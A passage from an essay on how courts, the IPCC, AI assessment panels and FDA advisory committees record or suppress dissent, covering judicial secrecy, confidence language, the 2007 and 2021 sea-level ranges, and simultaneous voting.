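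They also worry about authority. Raffaelli cites Josef Azizi, a former judge of the EU's General Court, and Gil Carlos Rodríguez Iglesias, a former president of the Court of Justice, among others, for the view that the EU's legal order is too young and fragile for public dissent. That was easier to believe in the 1950s than it is now. A 1994 draft of the International Criminal Court's statute banned separate opinions for a similar reason, to protect the new court's authority, but the final statute allowed them after judges from the tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda spoke up for dissents.

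A third worry, raised by Rodríguez Iglesias and another former judge, Peter Jann, is that a majority would stop listening to colleagues who could write separately, and that those colleagues would stop helping with the common text. Ginsburg's experience was the opposite, but she worked in a court where dissent was already routine.

The critics are mostly academics. Perju (2009), in *Reason and Authority in the ECJ*, called multiple judgments a "bold, but necessary" step that could help Europeans form a shared political consciousness. *Towards Separate Opinions at the Court of Justice of the European Union* makes a similar case, citing the eurozone crisis, which gave national executives more power and left citizens with fewer ways to contest what the EU did. *Comment on Katalin Kelemen* dismisses the argument about pressure from governments as hard to believe and suggests that many judges just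 prefer to work behind "a smoke screen".

The judges know the Court from the inside, but their view of dissents may partly reflect the fact that judges seem to like the system they work in. Judges at the European Court of Human Rights, who may dissent, overwhelmingly favour the right to do so. Scholars have an interest too, because published votes give them something to study. Without published votes, some scholars infer individual judges' preferences from indirect signs, and a judge may end up with a reputation for votes he or she never cast.

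### The judicial trilemma

The law professors Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack gave the argument about reappointment a general form in *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017). They considered three things that people want from an international court:

- independence, meaning that judges can decide without fear of punishment or hope of reward;
- accountability, meaning that governments have some check on the judges, above all through reappointment;
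- transparency, meaning that outsiders can see each judge's position.

Dunoff and Pollack claim that a court can fully secure at most two of independence, accountability and transparency. If a government can see how a judge voted and also controls the judge's next term, the judge has a reason to please it and is less independent. Hiding the votes removes the government's basis for punishing a particular judge, but makes the court less transparent. Alternatively, judges can serve a single term. Their votes can then be public, but governments can no longer hold them accountable through reappointment. Dunoff and Pollack put independence first and would generally pair it with transparency.

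| Court | Judges' terms | Are individual positions public? | What gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Justice of the EU | Six years, renewable | No | Transparency |
| European Court of Human Rights, 1998 to 2010 | Six years, renewable | Yes | Independence |
| European Court of Human Rights since 2010 | Nine years, not renewable | Yes | Accountability |
| German Federal Constitutional Court since 1970 | Twelve years, not renewable | Only if the judge writes separately | Accountability |

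Unlike the Court of Justice, the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg publishes dissents. Article 45 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles any judge to deliver a separate opinion when a judgment is not unanimous, and the court's rules also allow a judge to state a dissent without giving reasons. By one count that Raffaelli cites, about 80% of judgments between 1999 and 2004 had a separate opinion, though by 2012 divided judgments were the norm only in the court's Grand Chamber.

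A series of cases at the European Court of Human Rights shows the value of this openness. The question was whether the United Kingdom had to legally recognize transgender people's gender. The judges said no by 12 to 3 in 1986 and by 10 to 8 in 1990, then unanimously said yes in 2002. Anyone who followed the votes knew in 1990 that the law might be about to change. At the Court of Justice, the same history would have looked like two refusals with no sign of division, followed by a reversal.

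Reports emerged that governments had pressured their national judges, as the trilemma predicts, and in 2010 the member states replaced renewable terms with a single nine-year term.

It is less clear how much the pressure had affected the judges' votes. Raffaelli reports an analysis of judgments from 1960 to 2006 that the court classed as important. When the court found a violation, the judge from the country concerned dissented in that country's favour in 16% of cases, and other judges did so in 8%. Another study in her review concluded that career motives had little or no effect on judges' behaviour. A judge may side with the home government because both were shaped by the same legal system, and a non-renewable term does not remove that influence.

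The Court of Justice seems to fit the trilemma, but its advocates general are an exception. They sign all their opinions and serve the same renewable six-year terms as the judges, yet nobody seems to doubt their independence. They only advise, so a government has less to gain by pressuring them. Some of the posts also rotate among the smaller member states, so not every holder can hope for a second term. Even so, their record suggests that the three values conflict less in practice than in theory.

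Keeping votes secret also does not fully protect judges from retaliation. In 2016 the United States blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, a member of the World Trade Organization's appeals body, because it objected to rulings by panels on which he had sat. Those rulings did not reveal how he had voted. A government that cannot see a judge's vote can still punish the judge for the result, even if the judge privately disagreed with it. This also makes reappointment a poor way to hold judges accountable.

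According to *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* (de Búrca, 2017), the legal scholar Gleider Hernández objected instead that the trilemma was too American in outlook, and he wanted to add a fourth value, the collective authority of the institution. His addition fits the Luxembourg judges well, since much of their defence of publishing no dissents concerns the Court's standing rather than their own jobs.

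### Germany after 1970

The German Federal Constitutional Court sits in two panels of eight judges each, called Senates. In 1966 the First Senate split 4 to 4 over a police search of the offices of the magazine *Der Spiegel*, and the judgment gave the reasons of both sides. Since December 1970, any judge has been able to publish a separate opinion (Klatt 2023, *Das Sondervotum beim Bundesverfassungsgericht*). The same law limited judges to a single twelve-year term, which removed the prospect of reappointment.

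The judges have used the right sparingly. Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff, who sat on the court from 2002 to 2014, wrote about one separate opinion a year, which made her one of its most frequent dissenters. In an interview with Chebout and Valentiner (2021), in *Sondervoten im Kollegialorgan*, she cited the political scientist Uwe Kranenpohl's count that only two judges wrote more than twelve separate opinions between 1970 and 2007, and another five wrote eleven or twelve. These numbers are very low by American standards.

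German judgments are still written jointly. The rapporteur writes a draft and the other seven judges rewrite it, which in Lübbe-Wolff's experience usually makes it much better. Most decisions still do not state the vote. She thinks the possibility of a dissent matters more than the dissents themselves, because everyone knows that a colleague can make an ignored argument public. The judges therefore try to understand one another and narrow their differences, and a judge who has won concessions on the main points doesn't write separately about the rest. This works only if dissent is optional, because a judge who had to publish every disagreement could not agree to withhold a dissent in return for a concession.

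She dissented less in later years, partly because she came to see the point of restraint and partly because she had less time. Two thirds of her separate opinions date from her first three and a half years. Dissents in her Senate fell after Andreas Voßkuhle became its presiding judge in 2008, although it was then deciding difficult cases about European integration. She attributes this decline to the way he ran the discussions.

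The feared loss of authority does not seem to have happened. The scholars Raffaelli cites on Germany and Spain found no damage to cooperation among the judges, and Lübbe-Wolff sees no harm to the German court's public standing as long as dissents stay rare. A Bundestag committee report of 2024 describes the court as firmly established. None of this shows what its standing would have been without the reform. The court also had nearly twenty years to build a reputation before 1970, so its experience is weak evidence about how a new court would fare.

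Lübbe-Wolff claims little for the long-run effect of dissents. German minority views have later become the majority's only in isolated cases, and nobody can know whether the law would have changed anyway. She worries much more about courts where most decisions come with dissents, especially the United States Supreme Court, where the votes often follow party lines. German judges need a two-thirds majority to be elected, which tends to keep out candidates whom only one side would accept. In December 2024 the German parliament wrote the judges' single twelve-year term into the constitution, but left the right to dissent in ordinary legislation.

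### Partial disclosure

The Court keeps its deliberations and the judges' votes secret, but since September 2024 it has published the written arguments that parties and governments submit in cases referred by national courts. It publishes them once a case is over, unless the author objects.

Some other courts have adopted practices between publishing no dissents and publishing signed dissents with the judgment. Greece and the World Trade Organization allow anonymous dissents, which Raffaelli mentions as an option for the Court of Justice that would not require a treaty change. Anonymity directs attention to the argument instead of its author, but specialists can often guess who wrote it. Latvia's constitutional judges sign their dissents, but the court publishes them later, in batches, so the judgment first appears alone.

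When Raffaelli wrote, an outvoted judge in Hungary's ordinary courts could put a dissent in a sealed envelope in the case file. The public never saw it, but if somebody appealed, the judges of the higher court could read it.

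## Disagreement in climate assessments: the IPCC

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for almost all the world's governments. It works by consensus instead of voting, as judges can, so it needs another way to deal with disagreements that discussion leaves open. Two United Nations bodies founded it in 1988. Its members are governments, but scientists write its reports, reviewing published studies instead of doing new research. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the effects of climate change and how to adapt to them, and Working Group III how to cut emissions.

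### From nomination to approval

Governments and other organisations nominate experts, and each working group's elected bureau picks the chapter authors. Under the IPCC (2011) procedures, the bureau aims for a range of scientific views and regions, so a chapter team may include people who have criticised each other's work in print. The authors write a first draft, which outside experts normally have eight weeks to review. A second draft goes to experts and governments at the same time. After publication, the IPCC puts the drafts, the comments and the authors' answers online. A patient reader can then see what reviewers objected to, though few people outside the field would think to look.

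Governments accept the long chapters without debating each line, and the authors remain responsible for the content. The Summary for Policymakers is the short document that most ministers and journalists rely on, and delegates approve it line by line in a session that the authors attend.

*Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues, 2024) describes these sessions, drawing on five years of observation and more than 200 interviews. About fifty authors draft a summary. Each sentence then appears on a large screen, in yellow while delegates discuss it and in green once they approve it. Only about forty governments take an active part, but any of them can speak as often as it likes, and approval needs everyone's agreement. Delegates can't add material that the chapters don't support, and the authors are supposed to control the wording. In practice, a stubborn delegation can win concessions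 by wearing everyone else out. The Working Group III session of 2022 finished more than 40 hours late, and delegates settled so many disputes by adding text, especially footnotes, that the summary grew by a third.

The authors also try to predict what governments will oppose. They often drop a statement or figure that drew hostile comments in review, so some disagreements disappear before the session starts.

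### The right to disagree, and who uses it

On paper, the IPCC's rules come close to a right of dissent. Lead authors must "clearly identify disparate views for which there is significant scientific or technical support". They must also record views that "cannot be reconciled with a consensus view" if those views are scientifically or technically valid. Under Principle 10, if governments cannot reach consensus on a report, "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Scientific differences go into the document, and differences over policy or procedure go into the session minutes.

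Formal minority reports on the IPCC's summaries are rare, according to *Scientific Consensus-seeking* (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022). *Aspiring to consensus* (Skea, 2025), a set of conference slides by the IPCC's chair, gives two examples of dissent recorded in footnotes, both from the Working Group III summary of 2007. The summary stated that nuclear power could supply 18% of electricity in 2030 if the price on carbon were high enough, and a footnote reads, "Austria could not agree with this statement." In the other footnote, Tuvalu objected to a reference to the "low costs" of using forests to limit climate change, and cited the page of the full report stating that costs rise significantly once other uses of the land are counted. Tuvalu's footnote is more useful than Austria's, which gives no reason, because a reader can check the objection.

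Skea's other examples concern the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C of warming. Saudi Arabia objected that the report's discussion of national climate pledges fell outside the agreed mandate. The United States said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings.

All four of these objections came from governments. The scientists' disagreements mostly appear only in the chapters, in text that the whole team signs. The recorded dissents are therefore a misleading guide to what climate scientists dispute.

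A 2022 dispute shows why governments seldom go as far as recording their dissent in a footnote. The Working Group II authors had written a passage about the risks of temporarily exceeding 1.5°C. China thought there was too little evidence and objected to singling out 1.5°C. After four days of discussion in a smaller group, China was the only country still objecting. Someone suggested using the procedure for differing views, which O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues describe as "a dreadful threat" in the IPCC because it shows a lack of consensus. Delegates then argued about whether to name China. In the end they added caveats, including a footnote explaining why the authors had high confidence in one claim despite limited direct evidence. A sentence about warming above 1.5°C now mentions that threshold only as an example. The report doesn't mention the dispute that led to these changes.

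This resembles the bargaining Lübbe-Wolff described at the German constitutional court, where the possibility of a dissent makes colleagues listen. But a German judge's dissent leaves the judgment intact, while a recorded objection at the IPCC embarrasses both the authors and the objector, so each has a reason to prefer vague wording.

### Confidence and likelihood

An IPCC report reduces much of the scientific disagreement to an italicised word or two. Authors assess the evidence for a finding by its type, amount, quality and consistency, and they assess how far the research literature agrees. They combine these two judgments into a level of confidence, from *very low* to *very high*. If they can also estimate a probability, they express it with a likelihood term.

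| Likelihood term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99 to 100% |
| Very likely | 90 to 100% |
| Likely | 66 to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33 to 66% |
| Unlikely | 0 to 33% |
| Very unlikely | 0 to 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0 to 1% |

The ranges overlap, so an event that authors call *likely* might have a probability of 70% or 95%. The terms can also make sentences hard to read. As an example of overuse, Skea cites a 2014 sentence about paths that are "at least about as likely as not" to keep warming below 2°C.

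Still, the vocabulary gives hundreds of authors in different fields a common scale, which ordinary scientific prose does not, so a minister can tell a well-supported finding from a tentative one without reading the studies. It also separates the probability of an event from confidence in that probability, which a single confidence score would mix up. Everyone can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but a 50% chance that an ice shelf will collapse may be little more than a guess.

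The confidence label omits the structure of the disagreement. *Medium confidence* may describe a finding based on a few studies that agree, or one based on many studies that conflict. Like the moderator model's score of 60, the label does not distinguish the two cases, and a government cannot learn from it who disagrees or why. "Agreement" here refers to the literature, so the label also doesn't show how the chapter's own authors would have voted.

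De Pryck and Hulme point out that even people who know the IPCC well disagree about whether its consensus statements give the minimum that nearly all experts accept or the full range of what experts think. The distinction matters little for many findings, but it mattered a great deal for those on sea level.

### The 2007 sea-level range

The West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 m. Most of it rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves around its edges help hold it back. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that warming could damage those shelves. In its first three reports, the IPCC nevertheless treated a large Antarctic contribution to sea-level rise within a century as improbable. According to an essay on the news site Common Dreams (2019), assessors found it easier to agree about the long run than about the near term, so they reported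 their shared conclusion that the danger was not imminent.

In early 2002, a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula disintegrated in about a month. The glaciers behind it sped up. Ice-sheet models of the time could not reproduce the collapse or its effect on the glaciers.

The summary of Working Group I's 2007 report gave a range of 18 to 59 cm for sea-level rise by the end of the century. The range covered the expansion of warming seawater, melting glaciers and the slow response of the ice sheets. It also assumed that ice would keep flowing at its recent, faster rate, according to a figure note (IPCC, 2007). It did not include any further acceleration.

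The IPCC openly labelled the figures a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". GRID-Arendal's *Projected sea-level rise for the 21st century* quotes its warning that "larger values cannot be excluded". The IPCC thought these changes were too poorly understood to justify a best estimate or an upper bound for sea-level rise. The full report did include a simple calculation. According to the chapter's summary, if ice discharge grew in proportion to global temperature, it would add 10 to 20 cm to the top of the range, raising it from 59 cm to between 69 and 79 cm.

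Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007), in *The Limits of Consensus*, argued that the caveat was not enough. Three of the four had worked on the 2007 assessment. Their main complaint was that policymakers anchor on the published figure of 59 cm and plan around it, and the caveat, if it reaches them at all, does not change that figure. The new upper bound was also lower than in the 2001 report, so a reader could easily conclude that scientists had become less worried about the high end, just when observations of the ice had given them more reason to worry. The 2001 summary had offered a figure for West Antarctica's possible long-term contribution, but the 2007 summary did not mention that ice sheet.

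The long extracts in Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* include the remedies the four proposed. They said the assessment could have drawn on past observations, or on expert elicitation, in which researchers systematically ask specialists what probabilities they would assign. For problems such as the ice sheets, they also suggested short special reports by small groups, "perhaps even by competing teams of experts". They thought the same weakness affected other parts of the assessment, including estimates of how much carbon thawing soils might release.

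Oppenheimer put the point more simply in an interview with Peck (2007), saying that the "IPCC doesn't say the two things at once." Readers found the range in one place and the warning in another. When Peck asked whether sceptics would exploit a franker account of the uncertainty, Oppenheimer said he fully expected them to but thought the science was mature enough to withstand it.

Five of the report's authors replied in January 2008. Their paper, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (Solomon, Alley and colleagues), accused the critics of "several misleading statements", including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the working group to understate the risk. It pointed to the warnings in the summary's text. In the same issue, *Response* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2008) answered that a number in a prominent table carries more weight than a qualification in the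 text, since people were already quoting the 59 cm without the caveat.

The critics have the stronger argument on that last point. The caveat was accurate and easy to see, but a coastal planner needs a number such as 59 cm to set the height of a sea wall, and can't do much with "larger values".

Their explanation of how the problem arose is less secure. For *The rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer interviewed people involved and studied the IPCC's documents. The interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. The main cause was the new data, which had undermined the models before anything was ready to replace them. New author teams and a new chapter structure made the task harder. Oppenheimer had been one of the original critics, so this finding counts for more than it would from a defender of the report. However, report authors may not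 notice a pressure they take for granted.

Other teams in the same assessment had reported a wide spread. Working Group II gave a range of possible long-term contributions from the ice sheets and stated how confident it was. Working Group I itself showed widely diverging estimates of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. The climate scientist Judith Curry, often a critic of the IPCC, reprinted much of the 2012 study on her blog. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012), she saw no misconduct in the decision, but she would have preferred the full range of plausible scenarios, with a note on what had changed since 2001.

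### The 2021 report and the same ice sheet

By the sixth assessment, researchers had several methods for projecting the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise, and these gave conflicting results. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) explains how the 2021 report kept that disagreement visible. The paper distinguishes ordinary uncertainty, which one probability distribution can describe, from ambiguity, where reasonable analysts produce different distributions and cannot agree on how to weigh them.

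The IPCC's technique is called a probability box. Suppose one method gives a central range of 50 to 80 cm, with a 17% chance of a lower value and a 17% chance of a higher one. A second method gives 60 to 110 cm with the same probabilities. The box runs from the lower of the two bottom ends to the higher of the two top ends, here 50 to 110 cm. Each method puts at least a 66% probability on that interval, so the IPCC can call it *likely* without deciding which method is right. The top ends, 80 and 110 cm, also show how much the methods differ on how high the sea could rise, which matters most to a coastal planner.

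For some emissions scenarios, including a low one and a very high one, the 2021 report has two such boxes. The first uses methods rated *medium confidence*. The second, rated *low confidence*, adds a set of projections based on the judgment of ice-sheet experts and a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. The report gives a likelihood label only to the first box.

| | 2007 summary | 2021 summary |
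|---|---|---|
| Main range for about 2100 | 18 to 59 cm across all scenarios | 28 to 55 cm with very low emissions, 63 to 101 cm with very high |
| Rapid loss of ice | Left out of the range | Outside the main range, but with figures of its own |
| High-end figure | None | Close to 2 m by 2100 and 5 m by 2150, with very high emissions |

The ranges in the right-hand column come from ICCI's *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report*, a summary by a network that campaigns on the world's ice. The IPCC's summary for policymakers presented the high-end rise as a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome that "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice sheet processes" (quoted in RealClimate, 2021).

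This addresses most of the 2007 complaint, because the warning now has a number, which appears alongside the main projection. Nobody signs the warning and the whole team accepts the text, so it is not a dissent. But readers who look it up in the chapter learn which methods produce the high figures, and for a question like this that is more useful than knowing which scientists believe them.

Naming the mechanism also allowed other researchers to test it. SciTechDaily describes a later study, led from Dartmouth College, that found one of the worst projections highly unlikely, though the researchers still considered the loss of polar ice dire. Lipscomb and co-authors (2025) think planners should not have acted on an influential study of rapid Antarctic retreat. They warn of badly chosen defences and of "whiplash" when the science changes, and want a diverse group of experts to judge whether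 new results are solid enough to act on. By contrast, a paper from April 2026, summarised in ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026), argues that ice-sheet models still miss some processes and may understate sea-level rise.

Reporting an extreme possibility has costs too. A city that builds for 2 m of sea level rise and gets 70 cm has wasted money. The low-confidence label is meant to prevent this, but it works only if planners keep the label with the number.

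### Should scientists write minority reports?

The philosopher Haixin Dang would go further than a second range. In *Minority Reports*, Dang (2023) argues that when a scientific group fails to reach consensus, it should publish a minority report next to the majority's. She makes the familiar objection that consensus shrinks to whatever everybody can accept. She also objects to majority reporting. Members may support a conclusion for conflicting reasons, as Judges B and C did in the contract case, and a majority text can hide this along with the minority's evidence. Seeing the rival view can also help readers understand the main one, because it shows which alternatives the majority rejected.

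Dang's model is the United States Supreme Court. She contrasts it with the European Court of Human Rights, which she mistakenly believes requires consensus; its judges regularly publish dissents. She also gives two scientific examples. The first is the Many Smiles Collaboration, which brought together 21 laboratories to test whether facial expressions influence emotions, and recruited both believers and critics. Its members agreed in advance that anyone with a substantial objection could publish it as a supplement. The second is a US National Institutes of Health programme in which expert panels produced more than 160 reports on disputed medical questions between 1977 and 2013. These reports could include minority statements.

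Dang considers several objections, including that open disagreement would damage the group's cohesion. She thinks such fears are overblown, because a scientist who can write separately no longer has to choose between giving in and leaving. Members of Many Smiles reported that the arrangement reassured them, but nobody there wrote a dissent, since the main text could accommodate the remaining disagreements. The project is decent evidence that having the option does no harm, but it doesn't show what happens to a team after someone uses it. The German court offers better support for her view, because its judges occasionally dissent and still write their judgments together.

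Dang responds to the worry about fringe views by arguing that a group of reasonable people who care about the truth will not produce many. If the group includes a few cranks, discussion should separate the serious objections from the rest. This answer depends on how members are chosen. It also gives the majority a say in which objections count as serious, even though the majority has an interest in dismissing them. The IPCC's rule has the same weakness, because it protects only scientifically "valid" views and lets lead authors decide which views are valid. Some filter is still necessary. A sensible compromise would be to require objectors to cite published evidence, whether or not the majority finds it convincing. The ice-cliff model met that test and belonged in the 2021 report, regardless of how it fared later.

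The objection Dang takes most seriously is elite capture, in which powerful interests use minority reports to cast doubt on the science and delay action. Tobacco companies showed how effective such doubt can be. She proposes that members sign both reports so that readers know who is speaking, and concedes that some groups may be too exposed to outside pressure to use the model. Signatures are a weak defence because, although they help if readers also know who pays the signatories, a government or company that wants to create doubt would welcome a distinguished signatory. Signing also exposes honest dissenters to pressure, as the Court of Justice's defenders feared for judges. Both problems are serious in climate science, and the existing record of government reservations suggests that the governments that entered them would be the first to exploit minority reports.

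Dang also doesn't expect minority reports to become more common. The NIH panels wrote three in 36 years, fewer than one for every fifty reports. She admits that the Supreme Court's history is evidence against her view. The low number is also hard to interpret, because panel members may have agreed, or they may have been reluctant to dissent, as Epstein and colleagues found busy judges were.

A minority report might not have helped in 2007. Dang uses the sea-level range as an example of evidence lost to consensus, and writes that the authors left out the ice-sheet data altogether because they could not agree. That is too strong, given the caveats and the calculation in the chapter. The 2012 interviews also suggest that many of the authors, like everyone else, didn't know what the ice would do, so they had no rival estimate for their colleagues to suppress. A minority report needs a minority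 with a position to defend. When everyone is equally uncertain, a wide range with an honest label works better.

### The case for speaking with one voice

In the foreword to the IPCC's first report, in 1990, the working group's chairman, John Houghton, mentioned "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate". The foreword did not describe those opinions, and it called the assessment an authoritative statement of the views of the international scientific community. According to De Pryck and Hulme, the reasoning behind this attitude is that scientists who apply the same methods to the same evidence ought to reach the same conclusion, and that if they don't, they may have given up too early or let their personal values interfere.

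This is too neat as a description of science. De Pryck and Hulme cite an experiment in which similarly qualified groups of experts reached quite different conclusions from identical evidence. But consensus can still be defended on practical grounds, because politicians can pick the conclusions they prefer from a divided report. Dang herself cites a study that found even modest scientific dissent lowers public support for environmental policy.

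Skea's slides include the best evidence for his side. In 1995 the IPCC concluded that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible human influence" on the climate. By 2007 it had *very high confidence* that human activities had warmed the planet, and in its latest assessment it called that influence "unequivocal". Oil-exporting governments approved each of those summaries along with all the others. O'Reilly, Vardy and colleagues observe that few countries now openly question the basic science at UN climate negotiations, and that a government can hardly dispute a conclusion it has approved. A majority report with a Saudi dissent would not have had that effect.

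Skea acknowledges that the method is difficult. By May 2025, the governments had failed over three full meetings to agree on a timetable for the next assessment, and at one meeting they could not even agree on the report of the previous meeting.

De Pryck and Hulme think that more of the IPCC's disagreements will concern values as it moves from whether the climate is warming to what societies should do about it. They want the IPCC to make active use of minority reports, expert elicitation and perhaps votes, which American drug advisers already cast on the record. That seems right for the chapters, where scientists are in charge. Government delegates, who already have a right of dissent, are the people best placed to use one in the summary, which is approved line by line.

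### Two assessments of artificial intelligence

Governments have since set up similar bodies for AI. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, grew out of a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Participating governments nominate members of an advisory panel, but the expert writers have the final say over the text, so governments don't approve it line by line as they do at the IPCC.

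The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, described disagreements in the main text. On the risk that people could lose control of advanced AI systems, it reported that some experts considered this implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe. This description is more informative than a single confidence term because it shows readers that experts disagree, not just that they are uncertain. But it leaves out how many experts hold each view and what evidence might change their minds.

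The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Like an IPCC assessment, its annual summary report is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, so a member who disagreed with the others could say so in writing without committing a government to anything.

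## Recorded votes in drug regulation: FDA advisory committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. When the evidence is hard to judge, it can convene an advisory committee, a panel of mostly outside experts. The members discuss the case in public, vote on questions the agency has written and explain their votes. Unlike the IPCC's authors, they don't have to agree on a text. Their advice doesn't bind the FDA, even when it is unanimous.

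### From briefing papers to transcript

Before the meeting, the company and the FDA's reviewers each write briefing papers on the evidence. The public typically sees them only two business days ahead, according to *Comments at the FDA’s Public Meeting* by Public Citizen, a consumer group that asked for five to seven. On a Tuesday, two days before the committee met, Alvarado (2026) described agency scientists' criticisms of Moderna's data in *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna’s flu vaccine*.

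Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs’ Advisory Committees*, give the standard size of a drug committee as 11 members, who serve for four years. The FDA adds specialists for particular meetings, so the number of voters usually ranges from 6 to 18. A consumer representative can vote, but the drug industry's representative can't. Most meetings last a day and go roughly like this:

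1. The company and the FDA's reviewers present their analyses, and the members question them.
2. Members of the public who have registered, often patients, give their views.
3. The committee discusses each of the agency's questions, still in public.
4. The chair puts a question to the vote, after clearing up any doubts about what it means.
5. All the members vote yes, no or abstain at the same moment, usually by pressing a button.
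6. The members state their names and votes for the record, and explain their reasons aloud.

About a month later, the FDA publishes a full transcript of 300 to 500 pages.

Urfalino and Costa contrast this with the Supreme Court, where the justices deliberate in private and publish long written reasons. Advisory committee members deliberate in public and give only short spoken explanations, in which they often name a single consideration without saying why it outweighed the others. The transcript is therefore a good record of what worried each member, but it rarely contains anything as complete as a dissenting opinion.

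The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) rejects secret ballots because each opinion should be "clearly understood and identified with that expert". Urfalino and Costa draw another argument against secret ballots from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A secret ballot protects voters from anyone who might punish them for their vote, which is what the EU's judges fear from governments. But it does not remove the conflict of interest of a voter who owns shares in the company, because approval raises the value of the shares whether or not the vote is secret. A public vote at least lets outsiders compare votes with financial ties. After a 2005 meeting on painkillers, a study for The New York Times found that 10 of the 32 voting members had ties to drug companies.

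### From voting in turn to voting at once

Until the summer of 2007, members voted one after another. The first gave a name, a vote and any reasons, then passed the microphone to the next. The FDA worried that early votes would sway later ones, especially in front of a passionate audience. (AI agents that read one another's answers before giving their own run a similar risk.)

A transcript can't usually show this kind of conformity, because nobody knows how a late voter would have voted alone. Urfalino and Costa found a few members whose remarks revealed it. In 2003, a committee was deciding whether it could dismiss a safety concern about a lung drug. One member thought everyone's answer should be no, with caveats, but voted yes "to go along with what I have heard here so far". The result was 12 to 0. In 2005, a member of the same committee switched from no to yes on a warning label after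 colleagues who had voted yes voiced the same caveat that had led the member to vote no.

The largest study of the change is *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, by the business-school researchers Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou. They collected transcripts of 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016, with 1,091 votes. About 45% of votes were unanimous before the change and 26% after. After adjusting for differences in the products, the questions and the committees' membership, they estimated a smaller drop, from 45% to 32%.

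Conformity during the vote seems to explain only part of this. Chan and Markou measured how widely each meeting's vocabulary spread, using software that places words with similar meanings close together in a mathematical space. Discussions were broader after 2007, and this accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity. Members also put more questions to one another by name and shared the speaking time more equally. The researchers' explanation is that people who expect to hear their colleagues' votes and reasons before casting their own have less need to ask about them during the discussion.

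The recommendations may have improved too. Companies later withdrew 6 of the 70 drugs from the earlier period that committees had backed and the FDA had approved, and 5 of the 145 from the later period. These numbers are too small to prove much. The evidence on boxed warnings, the most serious kind the FDA puts on a label, is stronger. Among drugs approved without such a warning, 33% of those from the earlier period and 9% of those from the later period received one afterward. But all the committees changed their procedure at once, which left no control group, and the FDA tightened its conflict-of-interest rules at about the same time.

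### "Yes, but"

The reform also separated the vote from the explanation. Urfalino and Costa consider this as important as making the votes simultaneous. When members voted aloud, they could attach conditions, and the chair might count "yes, but only for children" as a yes, even though the member had answered a different question from the one the FDA asked.

Urfalino and Costa examined all 38 votes at 13 drug meetings between January 2005 and July 2007 and separated these conditional answers from the rest. The three votes below concerned anti-inflammatory drugs. Merck had withdrawn one such drug, Vioxx, in 2004 because of heart risks.

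| Question | Official count | Count with conditional answers separated |
|---|---|---|
| Should Vioxx return to the market? | 17 yes, 15 no | 13 yes, 4 "yes, but", 15 no |
| Should Bextra stay on the market? | 17 yes, 13 no, 2 abstentions | 14 yes, 3 "yes, but", 13 no, 2 abstentions |
| Is Celebrex safe for children with arthritis? | 7 yes, 8 no, 1 abstention | 3 yes, 4 "yes, but", 8 no, 1 abstention |

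In the Celebrex vote, four members said yes for short-term use only. Dr. Morris asked to answer "yes, short term; no, long term", but was told to choose and voted no. The count therefore put Dr. Morris on the opposite side from four members with much the same opinion.

Conditional answers decided only one of the 38 results, the Vioxx vote, and the FDA did not follow it. Most of the other votes were too lopsided for a few conditional answers to change the outcome. Since 2007, members have had to give a plain answer first and their conditions afterwards. This makes the count clearer, but anyone who reads only the count will miss the conditions. Abstentions rose from 0.5% to 4%, perhaps because members who would once have said "yes, but" could no longer vote that way.

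### How often the FDA follows the vote

Three studies compared committees' votes with what the FDA later did: Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*; Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*; and Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*.

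| Study | Meetings compared | Years | FDA action matched the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 376 | 2008 to 2015 | 78% |
| Daval and colleagues | 298 | 2010 to 2021 | 88% |
| Chaudhry and colleagues | 88 | 2017 to 2021 | 85% |

The studies seem to conflict on the remaining cases. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was stricter than its advisers in 75% of them. Daval and colleagues found that when the FDA departed from a vote on a new drug, it usually approved a drug the committee had opposed.

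Much of the difference comes from the length of follow-up. Daval and colleagues found that one year after the vote, the FDA had followed favourable and unfavourable votes about equally often (85% and 88%). By November 2022, it had approved 97% of the drugs with a favourable vote but also a third of those with an unfavourable one. Approval after an unfavourable vote typically came almost two years later, often with new evidence that the committee never saw, so many of these approvals don't show that the FDA overruled the committee.

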